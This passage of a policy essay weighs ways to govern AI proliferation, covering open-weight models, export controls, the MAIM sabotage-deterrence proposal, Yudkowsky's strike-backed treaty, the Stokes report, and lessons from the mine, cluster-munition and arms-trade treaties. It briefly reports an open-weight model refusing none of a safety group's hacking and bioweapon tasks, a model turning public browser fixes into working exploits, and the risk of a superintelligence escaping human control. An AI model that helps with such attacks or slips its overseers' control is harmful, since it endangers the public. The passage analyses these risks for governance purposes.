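AI does badly on that test as well. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the owner may never find out. A company can log what customers ask a model on its own servers, but not what anyone asks a copy running elsewhere. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, an article in the Arms Control Association's magazine, consider what this means for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They wrote soon after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong model that users could run and modify on local hardware. When a group does this, they argue, a government cannot detect misuse, enforce refusals or verify the end use, and verifying end use is central to export licensing. The refusals may also be weak to begin with. GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that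 the safety group SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026).

Pan and Cheng doubt that existing institutions can adapt. Diplomats in the nuclear forums seldom know much about AI, and the IAEA lacks the staff to update its guidance as fast as the technology changes and has no mandate to monitor models. Pan and Cheng propose treating the danger like pollution. Developers and users would pay a global tax that rose with a model's potential to help build such weapons, and companies could offset it by funding or building tools against proliferation, such as software that screens export records for suspicious buyers. Responsible developers might also get easier access to chips. But the tax would work partly by persuading companies to restrict their most dangerous models, which is again control at the source, and it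 would reach only developers that some government could tax.

### Futile, or only temporary

Some people who hold this view come close to calling control futile. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that nobody can control a technology that "gets more than a hundred times cheaper to do in half a decade". *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) quotes the line and calls it "overly deterministic", arguing that dangerous capabilities would spread without safeguards only through many people's decisions. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that non-proliferation is infeasible to enforce. They say that the know-how is already public, that states can easily afford the training, and that each fall in cost would require more draconian enforcement. Lambert writes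 that "you cannot effectively ban digital products", so heavy regulation of open models would only slightly delay the inevitable.

The weaker claim is that controls only delay the spread of AI capabilities. Horowitz and Kahn think export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up. Toner supports limited efforts to delay a capability becoming widely available. Supporters of chip controls often agree. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says such measures may influence when capabilities spread, and to whom, rather than whether they do. Narayanan and Kapoor moved towards this position in 2026. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they estimate that the time gained is a few months at most, but grant that limits on access might help in the short run. Even Lambert wants the best models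 to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear.

The weaker claim is much easier to defend. Falling costs show that a control will eventually stop working, but they don't show that it achieves nothing before then. The American restrictions on encryption software, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a warning, also lasted for years before the government gave them up. Whether a six-month delay is worthwhile depends on what people do with the time.

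### Preparing for wide access

Toner calls the interval between a capability's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". During it, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen the likely targets. For biological attacks, this includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Narayanan and Kapoor would also track dangerous materials more closely, because an attacker with perfect instructions still needs ingredients, equipment and practical skill. This approach still uses licensing and inspection, but applies them to pathogens, which are physical, rather than to AI models.

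Hacking has no equivalent ingredient, so limiting the harm depends entirely on defence. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and payments to outsiders who report flaws. They are encouraged by the record of fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have been better than people at finding some kinds of flaw for years, and anyone can download one. They have still helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders have better access to their own systems.

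However, a defender must also deliver the repair, and that takes time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so an attacker could use them to find the flaws. A browser can update itself, but a hospital with old equipment may need months to install a fix, which could use up the whole buffer.

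Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument for resilience is that it still works when a secret gets out. A regime that depends on keeping models scarce can fail all at once, after one leak or one breakthrough in cheap training, and the damage is worse if nobody has prepared for it. They also worry that, even without such a failure, the regime would require licences for new releases, limit open research, and make so many services depend on a few approved models that one flaw would expose them all. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* likewise predicts that AI security will resemble fraud prevention more than non-proliferation. Horowitz and Kahn would leave much of AI governance to existing regulators and standards bodies, as in civil aviation.

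A government can restrict access to AI and prepare for its spread at the same time, but Lambert fears that heavy restrictions would lead people to think the problem was solved. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which governments have found harder to carry out than restrictions. They admit that it needs money from legislatures and work from many agencies, companies and local bodies, and that the US government has been bad at organising this. Restricting a handful of AI companies, by contrast, may take only an order from the president.

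Toner acknowledges limits to her argument. She is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, and she applies her case against non-proliferation only to misuse by people. Societies have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in the wrong hands, she writes, but none of adapting to machines more capable than people. Export controls cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but she thinks they might well limit how many developers can assemble the hundreds of thousands needed at the frontier, and that location checks on chips could help to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that open releases and competition, which they favour as sources of resilience, could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

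## The view that limits on AI need a threat of sabotage or strikes behind them

An embargo works only on a state that has to buy from someone else, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. Neither does much to restrain a great power that already has enough chips and has decided to build superintelligence. Some strategists therefore think limits on AI will hold only if such a state expects to lose its data centres to sabotage or strikes when it exceeds them.

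People who hold this view disagree about what the threat is for. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that rival powers will threaten each other's AI projects anyway, and want to make the threats predictable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants a treaty that halts the most advanced AI work, enforced by air strikes as a last resort. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wants the US government to work out in advance when and how it might intervene against a Chinese project.

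### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their proposal in March 2025 and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

The proposal starts from the fear that a rival will build superintelligence and keep control of it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that this rival could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might even escape the threat of nuclear retaliation. It adds that an American promise to use the system peacefully would not reassure Russia. A rival might also lose control of its superintelligence, which would endanger every country, including the rival's own allies.

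Both dangers are worse if progress suddenly speeds up. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs a better one. If that compressed ten years of research into one, a lead of a few months could become too large to close. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, doubt that any state would get so far ahead, because the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion, and that governments cannot stake their security on the companies being wrong.

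Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a government frightened by a rival's AI project to begin with espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where. It might then turn to covert sabotage. An insider could tamper with the training data, or hackers could corrupt a training run so that the finished model performed poorly. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply would come next, followed by missiles or bombs. In the worst case, the government would threaten targets unrelated to AI. The three think bombing would probably be unnecessary, because the quieter methods would be enough.

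The argument up to this point is a prediction, which they believe already roughly describes relations between the AI powers. They also propose measures to stop the sabotage from turning into a war. Governments would tell one another which activities would provoke which response. They would build up their cyberweapons to have options short of bombing, and put large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They would leave ordinary commercial AI alone. They would also avoid fortifying their own projects, because a rival might take a fortified data centre as a sign that its owner was about to seek dominance. Inspections and location checks on chips could later replace some spying.

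### Acting before the feared event

Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on the threat of punishment after an attack. Each side keeps some missiles on submarines that the other cannot find, so a government can wait until it is certain that an attack has happened. MAIM requires a government to act before a rival's superintelligence exists, based on a forecast of what the rival is about to build. A government that waits for proof may lose the power to respond, which gives it a reason to act early. But if it acts on a mistaken forecast, it wrecks a harmless project and perhaps starts a war.

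Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction, and think the difference answers some objections. Wildeford and Delaney had argued that MAIM lacks reliable retaliation and that victims might not know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on identifying the attacker, because the sabotage itself removes the danger. They add that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can build something more stable, whereas mutual assured destruction has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades.

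They call this "preemption", and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But pre-emptive force normally means force against an imminent attack. Force against a danger that may arise later is preventive, and is much harder to justify legally.

The proposal has two wordings. In the paper, states seeking to survive "may threaten to sabotage" destabilising projects. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a version posted on an internet forum, they "may preventively sabotage" them. If a threat works, the data centre keeps running within limits, so an attack means that the threat failed or that nobody made it clearly enough to be heeded.

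### A treaty with air strikes behind it

In *Time* magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky proposed that governments shut down the large computing clusters used to train AI, track every advanced chip sold, and set a worldwide ceiling on training that would fall as algorithms improved. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, members should be ready to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that they should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and that the nuclear powers among them should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

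Yudkowsky goes this far because he expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, whoever builds it. Hendrycks and his co-authors share the worry about losing control, but MAIM also depends on each state's fear that its rival will succeed. Yudkowsky thinks an American project is as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. Each government would therefore have its own reason to want the limit, and strikes would be used only against those that broke it anyway.

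MIRI has since turned the idea into a draft agreement, and Scher worked out his detection mechanisms for it. The United States and China would lead the coalition. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with measures ranging from sanctions to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, could destroy its AI hardware.

A ceiling on compute is a clearer line than a judgement about who is close to superintelligence, but a low ceiling is hard to enforce from the air. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, suggest that nobody should be allowed more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. At 1.3 kilowatts each, eight chips draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as four electric kettles, so no air force could find them. Strikes could enforce the treaty against a government that built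 openly on a large scale, but police and inspectors would have to enforce it in other cases.

The government most able to build on that scale outside the treaty would probably also have nuclear weapons, so a strike could lead to nuclear war. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely one thinks extinction is. For someone who thinks it nearly certain, almost any risk of war is smaller. Someone who puts it at 2% would have to compare it with a chance of nuclear war that might be just as large, and ask how much of the 2% the strike would remove.

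### The Stokes report

Stokes is deputy head of Indo-Pacific research at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In his CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, he assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is imminent or already exists, and examines how it would change the rivalry between the United States and China. AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence because it need only match people.

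The summary lists nine recommendations and does not mention bombing. One is to rehearse when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. Others are to set up diplomatic channels with China, track the inputs to AGI, and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

In the body of the report, Stokes goes further and considers espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes, including strikes before China has AGI. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes him as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He also writes that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the United States and China. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*,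 published on the French technology site Developpez.com, reports that he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

The headlines left out much of this nuance. Wilkins's title includes the word "consider", but a week later Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributed the blunter instruction to Stokes. An exercise might well persuade officials that a strike was a terrible idea, and Stokes gives them several reasons to think so. Still, asking intelligence agencies what they would need for an attack goes beyond a thought experiment, and critics can fairly treat it that way. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government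 Oversight in Washington, said that striking data centres over their possible future use would be "the height of recklessness".

Chinese news outlets picked up the story within days. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the news site Guancha (观察者网), complained that a technology which does not yet exist had become a pretext for attacking civilian infrastructure, and that this would push technological competition towards a hot war. In *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), the Shanghai outlet Kankan News (看看新闻全球眼) called the report inflammatory and interviewed Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute. Its headline attributes the talk of attack to American desperation. Deterrence requires the other side to understand that the threat is conditional, roughly "we will leave you alone unless you do this", and neither outlet presented the idea that way. However, this was press comment and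 may not reflect what Chinese officials think.

Stokes also gives less support to MAIM than the coverage suggests. According to CNAS's summary, AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to find uses for it that worked and were worth the cost. The summary also says that AGI's arrival might be neither a single event nor observable by outsiders. If Stokes is right, rival states would have less reason to strike and more difficulty knowing when to do so.

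### No clear red line

A threat deters only if the other side knows roughly what would trigger it. Critics say that MAIM has no clear red line because nobody can say exactly when a model becomes a superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the red line is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their own successors without human involvement. They write that disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were doing this.

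David Abecassis, a researcher at MIRI, objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years according to most projections. They add that if those projections are wrong, better inspection would let states agree on earlier red lines with more margin.

They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. Laws also work with imprecise words like "reasonable".

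One weakness of the analogy with the power grid is that everyone notices a blackout, even if they argue about how bad it was, whereas a recursion would happen inside a company and probably come on gradually. AI systems might propose, run and interpret every experiment while an employee approved each one without reading it. A rival could reasonably say that this crossed the line, while the company could truthfully reply that a human was involved. Governments might narrow that disagreement through talks beforehand, but only if companies were willing to describe how they work.

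### Poor visibility

Even a clear line is little use if a government cannot tell who has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, warns that rivals will see little of each other's progress and that sudden jumps in capability could catch them off guard. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, fear premature attacks based on bad intelligence.

An example with invented numbers shows how easily that could happen. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival has begun a recursion, and that its enemy's spies would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it had and 10% of the time if it had not. The chance of a true alarm is 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5%. About two alarms in three would be false, even with fairly good spies, because the event they are looking for is rare.

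Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that governments without a plan would have equally poor visibility and be more likely to panic. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a race would otherwise be peaceful, but it does not show that threats of sabotage help. A government that has publicly committed to act may find it harder to ignore a doubtful alarm.

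They add that security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax, so a capable intelligence service can learn a good deal. Lax security is an odd thing for a safety plan to depend on, because it also makes it easier for thieves to take the model weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* reflects this tension when it advises protecting weights against terrorists but not against the best state hackers. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On this account, a company that secured its weights very well would make the world safer from terrorists but possibly more dangerous in other ways.

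### Hardened and dispersed computing

A state that expected an attack could bury its data centres or spread them out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. It would also be hard to cool, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that hardening data centres takes money and time away from research, so a state that tried it would fall behind in the AI race. If it went ahead, other governments would have strong evidence of its intentions and could consider how to respond.

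These are good arguments about burying a data centre, but they do not address dispersal. The 32,000 chips in the earlier example draw about 40 megawatts. A developer could divide them among 40 sites with 800 chips each, and each site would use about one megawatt, no more than a large office building. An attacker would have to find most of the sites. Training would be slower, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the links between distant sites carry less than the cables inside one building. Dispersal also gets harder as projects grow. The 5-gigawatt training run that Belfield projected for 2030 would need 5,000 such sites, and it would be difficult to keep that many secret.

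Timing also limits an attacker. Once training has finished, the owner can keep copies of the weights in places that won't be bombed, so a strike could not destroy the model. It could still destroy the chips the owner needs to run the model on a large scale or to train a successor. How long a strike delays a programme, even when it hits the right buildings, has to be judged from past strikes.

### Doubtful credibility

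Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis question whether governments would have the foresight to act against a danger as unfamiliar as superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence services and cyber commands spy on rivals and prepare attacks on their networks every day, even when little is at stake. They also think that many American security analysts already understand the danger, and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. This makes espionage and hacking credible. It is much weaker evidence that a state would resort to bombing, which a head of government would have to order, knowing what might follow.

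Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its project, since it loses the project whether it stops out of fear or carries on and is sabotaged. Suppose that a government values winning the race at a hundred times what its programme costs. If sabotage ruins the programme and does no other harm, trying is worthwhile on average unless the sabotage has a better than 99% chance of success, which few saboteurs could promise.

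If a failed attempt also brought a penalty as large as the prize, the government would hold back once the chance of sabotage reached about 50%. But a penalty that large would mean something like a war. Deterrence by denial, which is how Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM, may therefore be too weak to stop a determined state without some deterrence by punishment. Much of the deterrence may have to come from the threats against non-AI targets that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reserve for dire circumstances.

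Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A state that refuses to back down still has to spend heavily on protection, which slows it down. If its rivals direct their threats at especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, it may choose safer ones. Rivals can also start with small acts of interference to show that they are alarmed and willing to do more.

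That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with their claim that sabotage deters even when nobody can trace it. An engineer whose training run fails for no apparent reason will probably look for a bug. The failure works as a warning only if the victim knows that it was deliberate, who did it and what the attacker wants to stop. The attacker then has to give up deniability, the main attraction of covert sabotage.

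### Escalation between nuclear powers

Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence is itself unilateral and coercive, and could count as an act of war, so a rival that disrupts the attempt is defending itself. They admit that few people see it this way yet, but they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger.

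Norms may well change, but deterrence depends on what the target believes now. If Chinese leaders regard a data centre as ordinary civilian infrastructure, as Guancha does, they will respond to a strike on it as the start of a war. American leaders would surely do the same if China struck one of theirs. Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but that was a smaller conflict, and neither of those countries has nuclear weapons.

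Hendrycks and Khoja intend the escalation ladder, from espionage to strikes, to prevent this outcome. Each side would have warning and a chance to settle before anyone was killed, and the danger would give both a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse. The hope is reasonable, since wary states seldom agree to intrusive inspection without pressure, but it assumes that both sides interpret each step the same way. A cyberattack meant as a limited warning about AI might shut down a power plant that also supplied a city or a military base, and the victim would have to guess whether more attacks were coming.

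### Delaney's estimate

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims. The first is that a great power would fear for its security or survival if a rival were about to build superintelligence alone. The second is that it would be willing to use cyberattacks or strikes to prevent this. The third is that the rival would back down. He gives these claims probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, which multiply to about 25%.

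This is the probability that the whole chain holds and the threat of sabotage stops the race. It is not the probability that superintelligence will be built, or that MAIM would be better than the alternatives. The other 75% covers three very different outcomes. There is a 30% chance that the power never becomes afraid, a 28% chance (0.7 × 0.4) that it is afraid but does not act, and a roughly 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that it is ready to attack but the rival continues anyway. The last outcome is the least likely of the three but by far the most dangerous, because it includes most of the ways MAIM could lead to war.

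The multiplication is valid if each figure is the probability of a claim given that the earlier claims are true. The 0.6 for willingness to attack, for instance, should be the probability that a government that is already afraid would be willing to attack. If the three figures were separate estimates, multiplying them would require the claims to be independent. Otherwise, the true answer could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

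The claims are unlikely to be independent. The more decisive superintelligence looks, the more a threatened state will want to attack, but the more reluctant its rival will be to give it up. A government is also more likely to threaten if it expects the other side to yield, which links the second claim to the third. Some of these effects would raise the 25% estimate and others would lower it, so it is hard to say whether it is too high or too low.

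The first claim depends on what leaders believe, whether or not they are right. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives reasons to doubt that AGI would leave a rival defenceless. Cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every incentive to try. Many critical systems are also cut off from outside networks, and according to the essay, an AGI would have no reliable way to cross that gap. (People have crossed such a gap before, when the Stuxnet worm reached Iran's isolated centrifuge controls, probably on a removable drive.) If leaders found these arguments convincing, the 0.7 and the danger of an attack would both fall, and MAIM would deter less, partly because there would be less to deter.

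## Whether treaties and shared rules restrained conventional arms

The treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade set no penalty for a government that breaks them, and nobody has threatened to bomb a government for doing so. If these treaties still changed what governments made, sold and used, limits on AI might also work without threats of sabotage.

### How a rule can work without a penalty

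The UN General Assembly's yearly vote on a resolution supporting the Mine Ban Treaty suggests that governments care about their reputation. The resolution received 142 votes in 1997 and 173 in 2024, and no state voted against it until 2023, although about 30 had never joined the treaty. According to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly survey by the campaign against these weapons, India, Iran, Pakistan and others abstain but say they share the treaty's humanitarian aims. Singapore votes in favour but has not joined. A yes vote does not oblige a state to join, but more than a dozen states did so after voting yes for some years.

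Once a treaty is part of national law, campaigners can take their own government to court. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court, relying partly on the Arms Trade Treaty, ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the decision on exports belonged to the minister, but required the licence to be reassessed. Such cases depend on parliaments passing the necessary laws, and ICBL-CMC find that more than 50 members of the Mine Ban Treaty have not passed adequate ones.

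Campaigners also do much of the monitoring. The mine and cluster-munition treaties have no permanent inspection body, so the groups that lobbied for them publish an annual report on each type of weapon, naming the states that use, make or sell it.

A rule can affect states that reject it by making a weapon harder to buy or less profitable to make. The United States never joined the ban on cluster munitions, but the last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making them in 2016. The company blamed weak orders and a political climate that made it hard to get foreign sales approved.

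### Mines and cluster munitions

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or pulls a tripwire, which may happen decades after the war it was laid for. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode lie on the ground like mines. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 (the Ottawa Convention) bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 does the same for cluster munitions. Both treaties therefore limit use as well as spread, but their record on use differs from their record on spread.

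Treaties have done best at eliminating stockpiles. According to ICBL-CMC, 94 members of the mine treaty have destroyed over 55 million mines. Mines Action Canada reports that 42 members of the cluster-munition convention have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. Nobody can steal or resell a destroyed weapon, so this achievement would partly survive if the treaties collapsed.

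Production and trade shrank too. More than 50 states once made anti-personnel mines. The 2025 survey lists 12 that still make them or have not ruled it out, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing them. Open sales almost disappeared. The treaty was not the only cause, because the United States stopped exporting these mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. The United States stayed outside the treaty but kept to that policy until November 2024, when it announced a delivery to Ukraine.

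The treaties did much less to stop use by states and groups that had not joined them. Russia has laid at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the surveys began in 1999. Armed groups often make their own mines, so a ban on trade barely affects them. Improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other kind.

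*2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity MAG, reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024. This total is a poor measure of whether states are obeying the treaty because it includes casualties from explosives left by old wars. Syria's casualties rose by more than half to 1,602. A co-author of the survey, quoted in Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), attributes this rise to people returning home after the war.

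The cluster-munition convention seems to have the better compliance record. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since 2008. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of them members, used the weapon between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The convention may have restrained its members, but the record would look the same if it had no effect and the states that expected to need cluster munitions stayed out.

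States outside the treaty are also trading cluster munitions again. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped production, but it has since agreed a three-year contract with the United States, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026) dates the contract to September 2025 and notes that Russia's forces used North Korean cluster munitions in Ukraine that year. The United States and Türkiye have disclosed plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine.

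Not all members of the mine treaty have complied with it. Greece should have destroyed its stocks by 2008 and Ukraine by 2010, but neither has finished. Videos and posts by soldiers suggest that Ukraine has laid anti-personnel mines, though nobody knows how many.

In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, another member of the treaty, of laying fresh mines along their border after several Thai soldiers were injured. A British mine expert judged from photographs that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most, while Cambodia insisted that they were old. Thailand used the treaty's procedure to ask Cambodia for an explanation through the UN Secretary-General, and Cambodia replied in October. The evidence was about as good as arms control usually gets, because the type of mine and its location were known, but the procedure had so far led only to an exchange of letters.

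### Withdrawals by states that fear Russia

Lithuania left the cluster-munition convention on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so. Twelve days later, its defence minister and those of Estonia, Latvia and Poland recommended leaving the mine treaty, and in April Finland announced that it also planned to leave. All five had left the mine treaty by 20 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lebanon has since joined, so the treaty now has 162 members.

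The treaty has lost only five of its 166 members, but all five have a land border with Russia. Fourteen states have such a border, and eight of them had joined the treaty. A sixth member of that group, Ukraine, declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension. Of the remaining two, Belarus is Russia's ally, so Norway is the only state that borders Russia, fears it and has kept the ban.

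The armed forces of Latvia, Estonia and Finland had recently seen no need for mines, which complicates the obvious explanation that these states gave up mines when they felt safe and wanted them back when they didn't. Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawing from the mine ban treaty in January 2024, and the commander of the Estonian forces told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that defending the country did not currently require mines. Finland's forces wrote in 2022 that they did not consider mines a critical capability.

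Mines may never have been worth much to these armies, in which case complying was easy and leaving was mainly a signal to Moscow. Or the armies may have learned to manage without mines because the treaty gave them no choice. The Finnish statement supports the second explanation, since it also mentions adapting operations to existing agreements. Finland had more than a million mines when it joined the treaty in 2012 and destroyed nearly all of them, which suggests it wasn't complying just for appearances.

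Finland now wants to replace the anti-personnel mines it destroyed under the treaty banning them. Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026) reports that the government hopes to sign contracts by the end of 2027 and start production by 2028, with the full order arriving in the 2030s. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Finland and Poland together plan to make millions. Leaving the treaty took Finland six months, but rebuilding its stocks will take years, even though about six Finnish companies could make the mines. A rule that leads a government to destroy its stocks and end production continues to delay rearmament after the government has rejected it.

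The treaty's exit clause may have hurried the withdrawals. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. The drafters wanted to stop governments from dropping the ban during a war. But the clause gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave while still at peace, in case it needs the weapon later. An AI treaty with a similar clause could give a member that feels threatened the same reason to leave early.

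### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, sets rules for when governments must refuse to sell conventional arms, from pistols to warships, but does not ban any weapon. Article 6 forbids a sale that would break a UN arms embargo or another international agreement, or if the seller knows the arms would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. For other sales, Article 7 requires the exporting government to assess whether the arms could contribute to serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime, and to refuse if it finds an "overriding risk". Each government makes its own assessment, so two members can reach opposite decisions about the same buyer and both claim to comply.

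The Arms Trade Treaty had 116 members in October 2025, including China, France, Germany and Britain. Russia never signed. The United States signed in 2013 but never ratified, and announced in 2019 that it did not intend to. By SIPRI's figures, Russia and the United States together made about half of the world's exports of major arms in 2020–24.

Members of the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) must report their arms exports and imports each year. Stohl and Bramlett (2025) found in *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* that members submitted 87% of the reports due for 2015 but only 69% of those due for 2023. The figure for 2024 was 64% by early October 2025, though late reports will raise it. Twenty-three members have never submitted a report.

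The decline comes mostly from states that were not reporting at the start. Members submitted 77 of the 112 reports due for 2023. The 53 members that had reported for 2015 submitted 49 of these (92%), while the other 59 submitted 28 (47%). Many of the missing reports would have contained little. Of the 41 members that had not yet reported for 2024, 26 were very poor countries or small island states, but the 41 also included France, one of the world's largest arms exporters.

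There is much less evidence of states refusing sales than of states reporting them. Stimson Center's *The Arms Trade Treaty at 10*, a review by the Washington think tank where Stohl and Bramlett did their study, credits the treaty with prompting many states to pass or reform export laws, and calls it "likely" that this raised everyday standards. But it finds no meaningful way for members to hold one another to account, and little effort to measure the treaty's effects. For most of the first decade, members hardly discussed actual sales at their meetings. A February 2024 session on arms for the war in Gaza was the first where participants exchanged specific information about sales to a current conflict, and it was too short for a proper discussion.

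Whether the treaty has stopped any sales is still unknown. To find out, a researcher would have to track members' exports to abusive buyers before and after they joined, and compare them with those of similar states that stayed out. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because the EU's members had already agreed on similar criteria in 2008, and those older rules might explain any fall in their sales to such buyers.

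### Shoulder-fired missiles

In November 2002, attackers in Mombasa, Kenya, fired two shoulder-launched missiles at an Israeli airliner with more than 260 people on board, but both missed. These missiles weigh less than 20 kilograms and home in on engine heat. The US State Department has counted about 40 civilian aircraft hit by them since the 1970s, with more than 800 deaths.

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tightened their rules the following year, agreeing to sell the missiles only to governments or their authorised agents and to consider first whether the buyer could keep them safe. Under the rules, buyers should store missiles and launchers separately, check the stock regularly, report any loss, and ask the seller before passing a missile on. Other groups of states adopted similar rules.

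Rules about new sales don't affect missiles already in badly guarded depots, so the United States also paid to have those destroyed. By 2011 it had helped more than 30 countries destroy over 32,000 missiles. This was a small share of the half a million or more thought to exist, but the programme concentrated on those most likely to be stolen.

Recovering missiles after they have spread is much harder. The CIA gave roughly 2,300 Stinger missiles to Afghan fighters in the 1980s and later tried to buy them back, often for more than $100,000 each. About 600 were still missing in 1996. Libya's government had acquired some 20,000 shoulder-fired missiles before it fell in 2011, and recovery teams had accounted for only about 5,000 by the end of that year. Chinese-made missiles reached Syrian rebels in 2013, although China's government had not sold to the rebels directly.

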